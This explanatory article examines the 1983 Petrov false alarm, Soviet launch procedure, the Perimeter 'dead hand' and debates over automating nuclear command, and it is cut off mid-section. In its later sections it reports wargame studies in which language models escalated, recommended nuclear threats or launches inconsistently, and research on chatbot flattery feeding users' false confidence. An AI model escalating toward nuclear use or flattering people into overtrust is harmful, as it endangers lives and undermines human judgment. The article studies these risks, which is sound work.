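# The Petrov case in debates over AI and automation in nuclear command and control

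## What happened in September 1983, and did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a command centre near Moscow classified signals from a Soviet satellite as the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false, though he could not be sure. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Petrov has since become famous as the man who saved the world, and his decision is now a standard example in arguments against letting a machine start a nuclear war on its own.

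Petrov worked in an early-warning system, which uses satellites and radars to detect missile launches, and computers and crews to assess the signals. Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything.

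The alarm came after US-Soviet relations had soured, as Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) recount in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, a study for the London institute Chatham House. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme of space-based missile defence. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they had mistaken for an American reconnaissance plane, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, show that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use that autumn's NATO exercises as cover for a first strike. Historians still dispute how deep the fear went.

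### The satellites and the alarm

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye", which Podvig (2002) describes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. It could watch the missile fields of the continental United States for about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four working satellites. The design allowed for nine. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven in operation on the night of the alarm.

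Unlike American warning satellites, which looked straight down, Oko viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would appear as a bright point against black space. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that this angle helped the sensors distinguish missiles from sunlight reflected off clouds or snow. The reflected light had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the sensors probably worked at infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Missile exhaust is rich in both gases and glows strongly at those wavelengths. The angle also delayed detection by a minute or so, because a missile stayed hidden until it had climbed at least 10 km.

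The satellites sent their data to the control centre, Serpukhov-15, where computers decided whether a signal was a launch. Operators could also look at a picture from the sensors. The journalist David Hoffman interviewed Petrov and reconstructed the night in his book *The Dead Hand*. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells Hoffman's account. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The system rated the detection as highly reliable. The system then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. Petrov then had to tell the command post of the early-warning army, one level up, whether he believed the alarm.

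### How sunlight could look like five missiles

The best explanation comes from Forden and colleagues, who reconstructed the event from orbits and optics. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, above northern Europe, where it was night. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles, would have reached the sun.

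Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one place. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and threw many times more light towards the sensor. High clouds also sat above much of the air that the designers had relied on to absorb reflections. On this occasion, the grazing view that was meant to keep sunlight out let a great deal in. The count of launches rose as one cloud after another began to reflect sunlight towards the sensor.

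Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, and it assumes that there were high clouds over Malmstrom. Two pieces of evidence support it. In 1984 the Soviet Union stationed a warning satellite over the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields from a second angle and avoid reflections that blinded the other satellites. According to Podvig, a high-level commission that investigated the alarm also reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. This fits the cloud explanation, in which the software misidentified light reflected off the clouds as missile exhaust.

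According to Chatham House's case study, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to square with a mirror reflection, which depends on where the observer is, so a satellite at another point in its orbit should not have registered the same five launches. Either a second satellite happened to be close to the same line of sight, or the detail is a mistake.

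### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50". His reasons for suspecting a false alarm were sensible, but each had a flaw.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five missiles. His training had taught him to expect a massive strike, and, as he told interviewers, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." This reasoning is better at ruling out a planned first strike than an accidental launch or an opening shot. Forden and colleagues, discussing a later Russian alarm, describe how a single missile could blind the warning radars ahead of a larger attack. Petrov's reasoning also depended on luck, because a large enough false alarm would have looked real by the same test. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the same reflections might have produced hundreds of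 false launches, in which case the Soviet Union might have fired.

He also had good reason to distrust the equipment. Oko had formally entered service only in December 1982. Of the first thirteen satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Petrov had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because he did not think the system could technically justify it in those conditions. But his doubts about the system were not evidence that no attack was under way. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, observes that operators who have lost confidence in a system are less likely to trust its warnings, whether real or false. Such an officer is less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to miss a real attack.

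Soviet ground radars also showed no missiles. A missile from Montana needs 25 to 30 minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and ground radars cannot detect it until it rises above their horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. For roughly the first ten minutes after launch, then, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were on the way, so an empty screen should not have changed Petrov's estimate of the odds of an attack. Later, an empty screen would have been nearly decisive evidence against one. A press account in the National Security Archive's collection puts the expected impact about 23 minutes after his decision. If that is right, he decided before the radars could have detected an attack.

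The visual check may have been Petrov's strongest evidence, but accounts of it conflict. Podvig writes that the operators looked for a missile and did not find one, while Chatham House says poor weather prevented the check. Not seeing a missile was evidence against an attack only if the view was clear.

### What he reported

Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported the alarm. Forden writes that he refused to pass it to his superiors, Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", and according to the press account he would not notify anyone. Podvig, Chatham House and Korducki all write that he called his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

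The alert may have reached Petrov's superiors automatically, leaving him nothing to withhold. Forden and colleagues thought this possible in 2000, since Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. Podvig is firmer in 2025, writing that the first alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically and Petrov's assessment followed. Chatham House leaves the question open. Podvig's version explains the phone calls, and it suggests that "refused to pass the alert" is a loose way of saying that Petrov refused to confirm it. Some caution is still needed, because nearly everything known about that night comes from memoirs and from interviews Petrov gave years later.

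The difference matters for the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a specified action cannot proceed without a person's decision. If Podvig is right, nobody was in the loop for sending the first alarm to Petrov's superiors, and they received his judgement as advice about a warning they already had.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, they later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov said this was because an award for him would have meant blame for the system's designers.

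### Would a confirmed alarm have led to war?

There was no American attack, so the false alarm could have led to war only if Soviet leaders had fired because of the alarm alone. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives the popular answer that Petrov's thinking "averted nuclear war", but its reason is that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have answered an American attack.

That policy is called launch on warning, and it means being ready to fire once sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is in progress and, in Podvig's account of Soviet practice, only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig argues that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose instead to retaliate after an attack with whatever weapons survived. In the early 1980s they began moving towards launch under attack.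 One reason was that, because of geography, Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. Another was that the planners did not need to save every missile. One Soviet document suggests that they expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive, and thought these enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The procedure, as Podvig reconstructs it, ran as follows:

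1. The early-warning system raised an alarm. Above Petrov's centre, the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could each assess it.
2. If the General Staff accepted the alarm, its duty officer set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
3. The leaders could issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command removed the obstacle. It launched nothing.
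4. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they were free not to.

Sunlight reflecting off clouds causes no explosions, so the false alarm should have stopped at the fourth step even if everyone had believed it until then. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command posts were ready to believe it, and he thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov. Earlier false alarms had also been caught. In January 1978, a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode during an official visit without telling his superiors. Warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, but the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody activated the launch procedure. Podvig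 told Korducki that in 1983 "nobody would've pressed the button", though he also credited Petrov with courage for contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was proud of.

Other sources describe Soviet practice differently. *Strategic Command and Control*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a system built on launch on warning, in which the General Staff could fire without political permission. Dvorkin (2015) lists launch on warning among the three kinds of strike that the Cold War produced, and Podvig (1994) himself called it a significant part of Soviet strategy. Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* often appears in English as launch on warning, but Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades in the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, used it for a strike ordered after the first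 warheads had landed. Podvig's later account draws on Khromov and is much more detailed than the others. However, it describes a procedure, and Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed leaders to launch on warning.

The reply to Podvig has force because nobody knows what frightened people would have done with a confirmed alarm, and Petrov did not know either. In Hoffman's reconstruction, Petrov was at a critical point in a chain that led to the General Staff and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. As head of the KGB, Andropov had started an intelligence operation to look for signs of an American first strike. Chatham House argues that men who already expected an attack would have found the warning easier to believe, and that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". The shooting down of the Korean airliner three weeks earlier shows how such a mistake could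 happen, because Soviet controllers misread the evidence and ordered a pilot to fire.

Yet shooting down one aircraft took far fewer decisions than starting a nuclear war. Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, and it says Petrov may have prevented the preliminary command, which is also Podvig's worst case. For a launch to follow, several command posts would have had to misjudge the alarm and the leaders would have had to abandon their own procedure, all within the ten minutes or so before the radars should have shown incoming missiles and did not. That could have happened, but it would have taken more failures than the usual story suggests, in which only one officer's word kept a software error from starting a nuclear war.

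The main safeguard in Podvig's account was a policy, which a government can change. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. An officer in Petrov's position today would therefore report to a government that says it may fire on warning, although Podvig suspects that the underlying practice has changed little because the geography is the same.

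## Why is the case cited against automated launch, and what do defenders of automation reply?

Petrov's job was only to judge warnings, but people cite him mostly in arguments about launch, especially against automated launch, in which a machine can start using nuclear weapons without a human decision at that moment. Most accounts leave out some of the steps needed to get from his job to the conclusion that launch should not be automated.

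### Lessons that writers draw from the case

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, opens his 2018 book *Army of None* with the alarm and asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. He answers that it would have followed its programming "without ever understanding the consequences of its actions", as quoted in AI and Faith's review of the book.

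The point about consequences is the stronger part of this answer. At the even odds Petrov gave, a sensible decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. Petrov knew what a nuclear war meant, but designers would have to build that consideration into a machine.

The point about programming is weaker than it sounds, because designers could have programmed a machine to ignore an attack of only five missiles, or to wait for the ground radars, and such a machine would not have launched in 1983. Petrov's best-known reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, could have been written as a simple rule, although someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Scharre also writes as if Petrov might have told his commanders to fire, but he could only tell them whether he believed the alarm.

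In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from their book *The New Fire*, Andrew Imbrie and Ben Buchanan draw a broader lesson from three themes: leaders feel a need for speed, they are tempted to automate to get it, and automated systems are dangerously prone to fail. They add that people placed far too much trust in the systems of Petrov's day. They assume that the Soviet Union "would surely" have fired if Petrov had confirmed the attack, but Podvig's account of Soviet procedure gives good reason to doubt this. The three themes do not depend on that assumption, because they concern the pressure that leads governments to automate.

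Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that heavier reliance on AI in nuclear command could produce more false positives (reports of attacks that are not happening) and more false negatives (real attacks that the system misses). They consider this especially dangerous when a system is immature or insufficiently tested, and they use the 1983 alarm as an example. They also cite John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, for the claim that automating more of early warning and command could raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear use. Borrie's chapter on the lessons of the Cold War appeared in a 2019 SIPRI volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Amadae,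 Avin and others.

The engineering lesson fits the facts well, since Oko had formally been in service for only nine months. But if Forden and colleagues are right about the cause, the alarm needed a rare combination of clouds and sunlight that testing could easily have missed. The lesson also does not rule out automated launch, because someone who favours automation could accept it and ask for more testing.

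President Vladimir Putin discussed the case on 1 October 2026 at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. He said any algorithm would have classified the signal as unambiguous grounds for a retaliatory strike, while an experienced officer doubted it and was right. Мамров (2026) quotes the passage in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti. According to Lenta.ru's *Путин вспомнил о спасшем мир от ядерной войны советском офицере* (2026), Putin credited people with instinct, intuition and the ability to make non-obvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones.

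Putin's claim about "any algorithm" is too broad, as is Scharre's answer, because an algorithm's response to five reported missiles depends on its rules. Putin called the strike an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which does not always mean launch on warning. In Khromov's sense of the phrase, an algorithm that followed the procedure would have waited for explosions, and there were none. By praising intuition, Putin also gives Petrov too little credit, since Petrov could list the reasons for his doubts.

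### The argument, step by step

Put together from these versions, the argument runs:

1. Early-warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
2. A machine with the authority to launch would fire on such a report.
3. A person who received the same report might doubt it and hold back.
4. A mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
5. Therefore no machine should be able to start nuclear use without a human decision at that moment.

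Nobody seriously disputes that false alarms happen or that a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe. But the claim that a machine would fire on the report assumes launch on warning, in which the machine is instructed to fire once sensors report missiles in flight. A machine instructed to wait for nuclear explosions on home soil, as Soviet procedure required in Podvig's account, would not fire on that report alone. The Petrov case is therefore strong evidence against automating launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against automating retaliation after an attack has landed. Opponents of automated retaliation need to cite a different failure, such as a sensor network misidentifying another event as a nuclear explosion.

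The claim that a person might hold back relies heavily on the example of one man. Imbrie and Buchanan write that Soviet protocol required Petrov to go by the computer readouts, so he did the right thing by breaking the rules. He was the only officer at his station with a civilian education, and he believed that most of his colleagues would have confirmed the attack. If he was right, another officer in his place would probably have behaved much as Scharre's machine would. Imbrie and Buchanan concede this when they credit "this particular human" with the outcome.

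Even so, the argument depends on only a modest claim about people. Suppose a system produces *f* false alarms a year and a person wrongly confirms a fraction *c* of them. A machine that launches on every alarm makes *f* mistaken launches a year, while one that needs the person's agreement makes *f* × *c*. Requiring a human decision therefore can't add mistaken launches of this kind, however poor the person's judgment, and it prevents some if the person catches any false alarms.

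Requiring a human decision can also add failures to respond, because the person might disbelieve a real attack, take too long, or be dead. The people who cite Petrov and the people who want more automation mainly disagree about how much that risk matters.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union worried about this failure too. Within two years of the false alarm, it deployed Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. A dead hand is a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack kills the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Imbrie and Buchanan describe its operation similarly.

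Perimeter had to be activated, a step meant for a crisis. It then monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system tested its communications with the leadership. If the link worked, someone was still there to give orders, and Perimeter stayed dormant. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead, bypassed the normal chain of command and passed launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker, who decided whether to fire.

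Perimeter thus kept a human in the loop for launch, but it automated Petrov's job of judging whether an attack was real. Sensors and a list of if-then rules determined whether an attack had happened. The officer in the bunker then decided whether to launch, a power Petrov never had, and had no superior to call.

Perimeter's duty officer would also have had much better evidence than Petrov. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, raises the air pressure and releases radiation, so the false alarm of 1983, which was caused by reflected sunlight, would not have set Perimeter off. A mistaken launch could have happened if a smaller or accidental explosion had coincided with a communications failure, or if a frightened junior officer had taken the machine's conclusion as an order.

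Defenders can also argue that leaders have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning if they trust that Perimeter will ensure retaliation in any case. Imbrie and Buchanan quote a former colonel of the Soviet missile forces who praised the system because it took sole responsibility off politicians and the military. Though critical of automation, Imbrie and Buchanan accept that automated command and control helped to make retaliation certain and so made a "tenuous stability" possible during the Cold War. They also report that a commander of Russia's missile forces has said that an improved Perimeter still works, though he gave no technical details.

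### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that the United States should have an automated system of its own. They returned to the idea in a later article there. Their argument, as Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, is that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones all shorten the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival. An enemy might destroy American NC3 before anyone could order retaliation, or rush leaders into a bad decision, and an enemy who believed this would work might be tempted to try. An automated system would ensure retaliation, so an enemy who knew that would have no reason to attack.

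Imbrie and Buchanan reject the conclusion but support the technical premise. They explain that a hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket near space and descends at five times the speed of sound. It can change course over long distances and fly too low for ground-based sensors to be useful. They add that machine learning could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines, which have long made a disarming first strike unrealistic. If those forces become easier to find, a country has more reason to worry that it couldn't strike back.

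Armed forces have already automated some conventional weapons for the sake of speed. In a Carnegie Council talk on his book *Army of None*, Scharre says at least 30 countries have air and missile defences of a type that can run in a fully automatic mode, because incoming missiles could arrive faster than people could respond. But these weapons shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft, and their mistakes are far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch. An interceptor fired at nothing is wasted, and one fired at a friendly or civilian aircraft kills the people aboard.

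Few scholars have agreed with Lowther and McGiffin. In their review of the debate, Schwartz and Horowitz note that even those who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems mostly see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. This is partly why the guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglecting more realistic threats.

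The published objections go well beyond the Petrov case. Critics whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite argue that a machine-learning system would be hard to inspect and would have almost no data on real nuclear wars to learn from. An enemy or a terrorist group could hack it, and it could act too fast for anyone to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city hit by a nuclear strike would not. Scharre gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose new software went wrong in 2012 and placed more than a thousand trades a second. The firm had no switch to turn it off and had lost $460 million by the time its engineers stopped the program 45 minutes later.

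The argument for a dead hand is weakest where it moves from short warning times to automation. A system like Perimeter addresses the fear that a strike will kill the president before he can give an order. It can wait for explosions and leave the final decision to a person, and it gains little from being fast. A system meant to launch before the missiles land has to act on warning alone, so every objection from the Petrov case applies in full. Shrinking warning times make this second, far more dangerous kind of system look more attractive.

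### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Another argument for automation is that it could make nuclear threats more believable in bargaining. A government that fires nuclear weapons at a country able to fire back invites its own destruction, so its threats to do so are hard to believe, particularly when it is not defending its own territory. Theorists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested that a skilful player would throw the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver would see that the car could not turn and would have to swerve. A machine that will launch regardless of what its owners later want would commit a government to its threat in the same way.

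Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin announces that Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch by themselves if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on.

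They ran the experiment three times. For the second and third rounds, they cut the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since their strong wording might have inflated the effect. The respondents in the third round were members of parliament (MPs). Because that sample was small, each MP read both threats, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
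|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both threats |
| Support for military action despite the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | About 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

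In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed military action, against 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Overall support for action was still between 42 and 47 percent, so automation was far from decisive. It also did not cause Russia the political harm that Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. People who read the automated threat were no more inclined to raise military spending or keep British nuclear weapons, perhaps because any nuclear threat was already alarming.

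The results for MPs are harder to interpret. In theory, people back down from an automated threat because they find it more believable, but the MPs were more inclined to back down without rating nuclear use as any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite to voters as an excuse for backing down. The MP survey had 117 respondents, all of whom could compare the two threats side by side, so its finding deserves less weight than the public's belief, found in both larger surveys, that an automated threat was more likely to end in nuclear use.

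Respondents also knew from the scenario that the system was on, which gave automation a large advantage. A real government would struggle to prove that, because it could keep a hidden override and its enemy would have good reason to suspect one. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat, and they leave its effect to future research.

Schwartz and Horowitz present their findings as a warning and say that the results do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems". Perimeter was meant to deter an attack on the Soviet Union, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, they stress that a similar machine could instead protect a state waging a war of conquest. The advantage would go to whichever government was willing to run the greater risk, and other governments might then feel pressure to copy it. Kahn had already pointed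 out that throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken fails if the other driver is not watching or has thrown out his own wheel too.

An automated threat is both more believable and more dangerous because nobody can have the second thoughts that people admire in Petrov. The Russian system in the survey fires when early-warning sensors report a missile launch, which is what Oko reported in 1983. In the survey's Estonian crisis, a false alarm of that kind would send a nuclear weapon towards Europe even if NATO had done nothing.

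## Would an AI, or a person relying on one, have caught the false alarm?

A machine that fired on every alarm would have launched in response to the false one in 1983. Under a more modest proposal, software would do part of Petrov's job, sorting real warnings from false ones, and people would still make the decisions. Whether that would make a mistake less likely depends on how well the software judges warnings and how people treat its assessments.

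### Petrov's doubt as a calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can express Petrov's doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles as simple arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose the prior, meaning the chance of an American attack on a given night before any alarm, is 1 in 10,000, and the system raises an alarm in 99% of real attacks and on 1 in 1,000 quiet nights. Ten million such nights would include 1,000 attacks, 990 of which set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 9%, which is some 900 times the prior but still means the alarm is probably false.

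Now suppose that only 2% of real attacks would show just five missiles, but 90% of false alarms would. About 20 of the 990 real alarms fit that description, against about 9,000 of the false ones, so the chance of an attack falls to about 0.2%. The same steps with a prior of 1 in 100, as in a severe crisis, give very different answers:

| Prior chance of attack (illustrative) | After the alarm | After seeing only five missiles |
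|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% | about 18% |

A programmer could write this five-missile rule in a few lines, but the prior is harder to supply. Both rows use the same evidence, so the roughly 80-fold difference between their final figures comes entirely from the prior, a political judgment that no satellite can measure. On these numbers, Petrov's own "50/50" would imply a prior of about 1 in 23. Either he thought war alarmingly likely that autumn or he gave the five-missile rule less weight than it has in this example.

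He would have had grounds for that, because the 2% is a guess about the enemy's plans. If 20% of real attacks would open with five missiles, rather than 2%, the 18% in the table would rise to 69%. The rule also discounts a real small attack as much as a false alarm, so an enemy who learned of it could open with five missiles on purpose.

Every warning system faces this trade-off between false positives and false negatives. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a model that adds waiting as a third choice. At each step the system weighs the costs of each outcome against what further intelligence might reveal, then either issues an alert or waits and repeats the process. In 1983, waiting would have given the ground radars time to detect any missiles. If radars detect 95% of real attacks in that time, a blank screen cuts the 18% chance of an attack to about 1%.

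### What AI could add to early warning

Software could do some of this better than a tired crew. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could combine satellite, radar and other intelligence faster than analysts can, a use the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is exploring. Agahi adds that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that estimates how likely an object is to be a missile from how fast and how high it flies and what shape it has.

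Some of these tools might well have caught the 1983 error. Sunlit cloud does not climb and accelerate like a missile, so a program that tracked motion could have told the two apart if the satellite's picture was sharp enough. A fault detector would have been less useful because, if reflected sunlight was the cause, the sensor was correctly registering real light.

Machine learning also handles events like the cloud reflections badly, because a program learns from past data, and earlier records might have included few examples of such a rare alignment. A program can learn from test launches what a rising missile looks like, but not how a nuclear attack would begin, so someone would still have to guess the 2% in the example, however advanced the software.

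The SIPRI paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) similarly distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. AI can be excellent at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines the answer, but poor at inferring what a government intends. Agahi also separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack.

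The problem is worse if the program displays "91%" without showing that it started from a prior of 1 in 100. That prior is a political assumption, but the output looks like a sensor reading, and an officer who thought the assumption absurd could not correct for it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can at least discuss politics, and researchers have begun to test them on nuclear crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put several in charge of invented countries in a wargame. Most escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The SIPRI paper cites that study as finding that models escalate more than people do. That comparison seems to come from a different 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, whose US-China wargame had no nuclear options.

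The largest of the newer studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The researchers wrote 76 escalation scenarios, put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the decision-maker's role, and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

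The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons (under 2% of answers), but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear threats and nuclear use averaged 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Differences in nuclear doctrine may justify some of that gap, but not the disagreement between identical runs. That disagreement would matter to an officer who wanted a second opinion, because asking again could produce a different answer.

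The language of the prompt can also change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran the same scenarios in several languages, 30 times each. In a scenario where the two sides were balanced, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Gemini Flash 3 showed no such drop in Japanese, so the effect does not hold for all models.

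In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 crisis games. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines strongly affected which model won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline and a third of them with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to winning 75% under a deadline. The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more escalatory one, which the opponent saw without knowing it was unintended.

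That comes close to Petrov's problem, but the opponent had to guess the intention behind an accidental move that had really happened, while Petrov had to decide whether anything had happened at all. The scenario that Jensen and colleagues print in full also states the enemy's strikes as fact, and it does not offer the option of asking for more information. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which models fight one another, contains an early-warning signal. The signal went off only if a player could see an enemy silo, and it never went off in the recorded matches. In all 46 that ended in a nuclear launch, the losing model received no warning that a weapon was on its way.

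None of these studies tests whether a model can do what Petrov did, which was to judge whether a warning was real. A proper test would give a model a mix of real and false warnings, let it wait or ask for another reading, and compare how often it and trained officers miss attacks or accept false alarms. The existing results are evidence about the advice a model might give once leaders believe an attack is real. They also apply only to the versions tested, most of which have successors.

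### People who trust the machine

Most proposals would still keep a person between the software and the leaders. That person might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) presents Petrov, who recalled "a funny feeling in my gut", as someone who resisted it.

Recent research suggests that chatbots make this kind of resistance less common. According to Defense One (2026), a news site on the American military, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's flattery gave its users false confidence. Neither study involved warning crews, who have training, procedures and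 a strong reason to be careful. But crews have only minutes, and Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that people short of time may fail to check a system even when they fully understand how it works.

Better software could encourage automation bias. In the earlier notation, *f* is the number of false alarms a year and *c* is the share that the crew wrongly confirms, so *f* × *c* false alarms a year reach the leaders with a human endorsement. Suppose AI cuts *f* by 90%. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises from about 9% to about 50%, so officers would be right to trust alarms more. But half of the alarms would still be false, and the crew would have had far less practice at recognising one. If *c* rose from one in ten to all of them, that would cancel the benefit. Any smaller rise would still leave a net gain, so automation bias alone doesn't justify keeping a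 worse system, but it is a reason to measure *c*.

Petrov knew how unreliable Oko was, which gave him a reason to suspect a false alarm. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for ten years would not have that advantage.

### How decision support can push leaders towards acting

Chernavskikh and Palayer examine decision-support software, which sorts, interprets or recommends but does not itself decide. They divide it into software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen next, and software that prescribes a response. They argue that all three kinds can push a leader towards escalation, even though only the last recommends an action.

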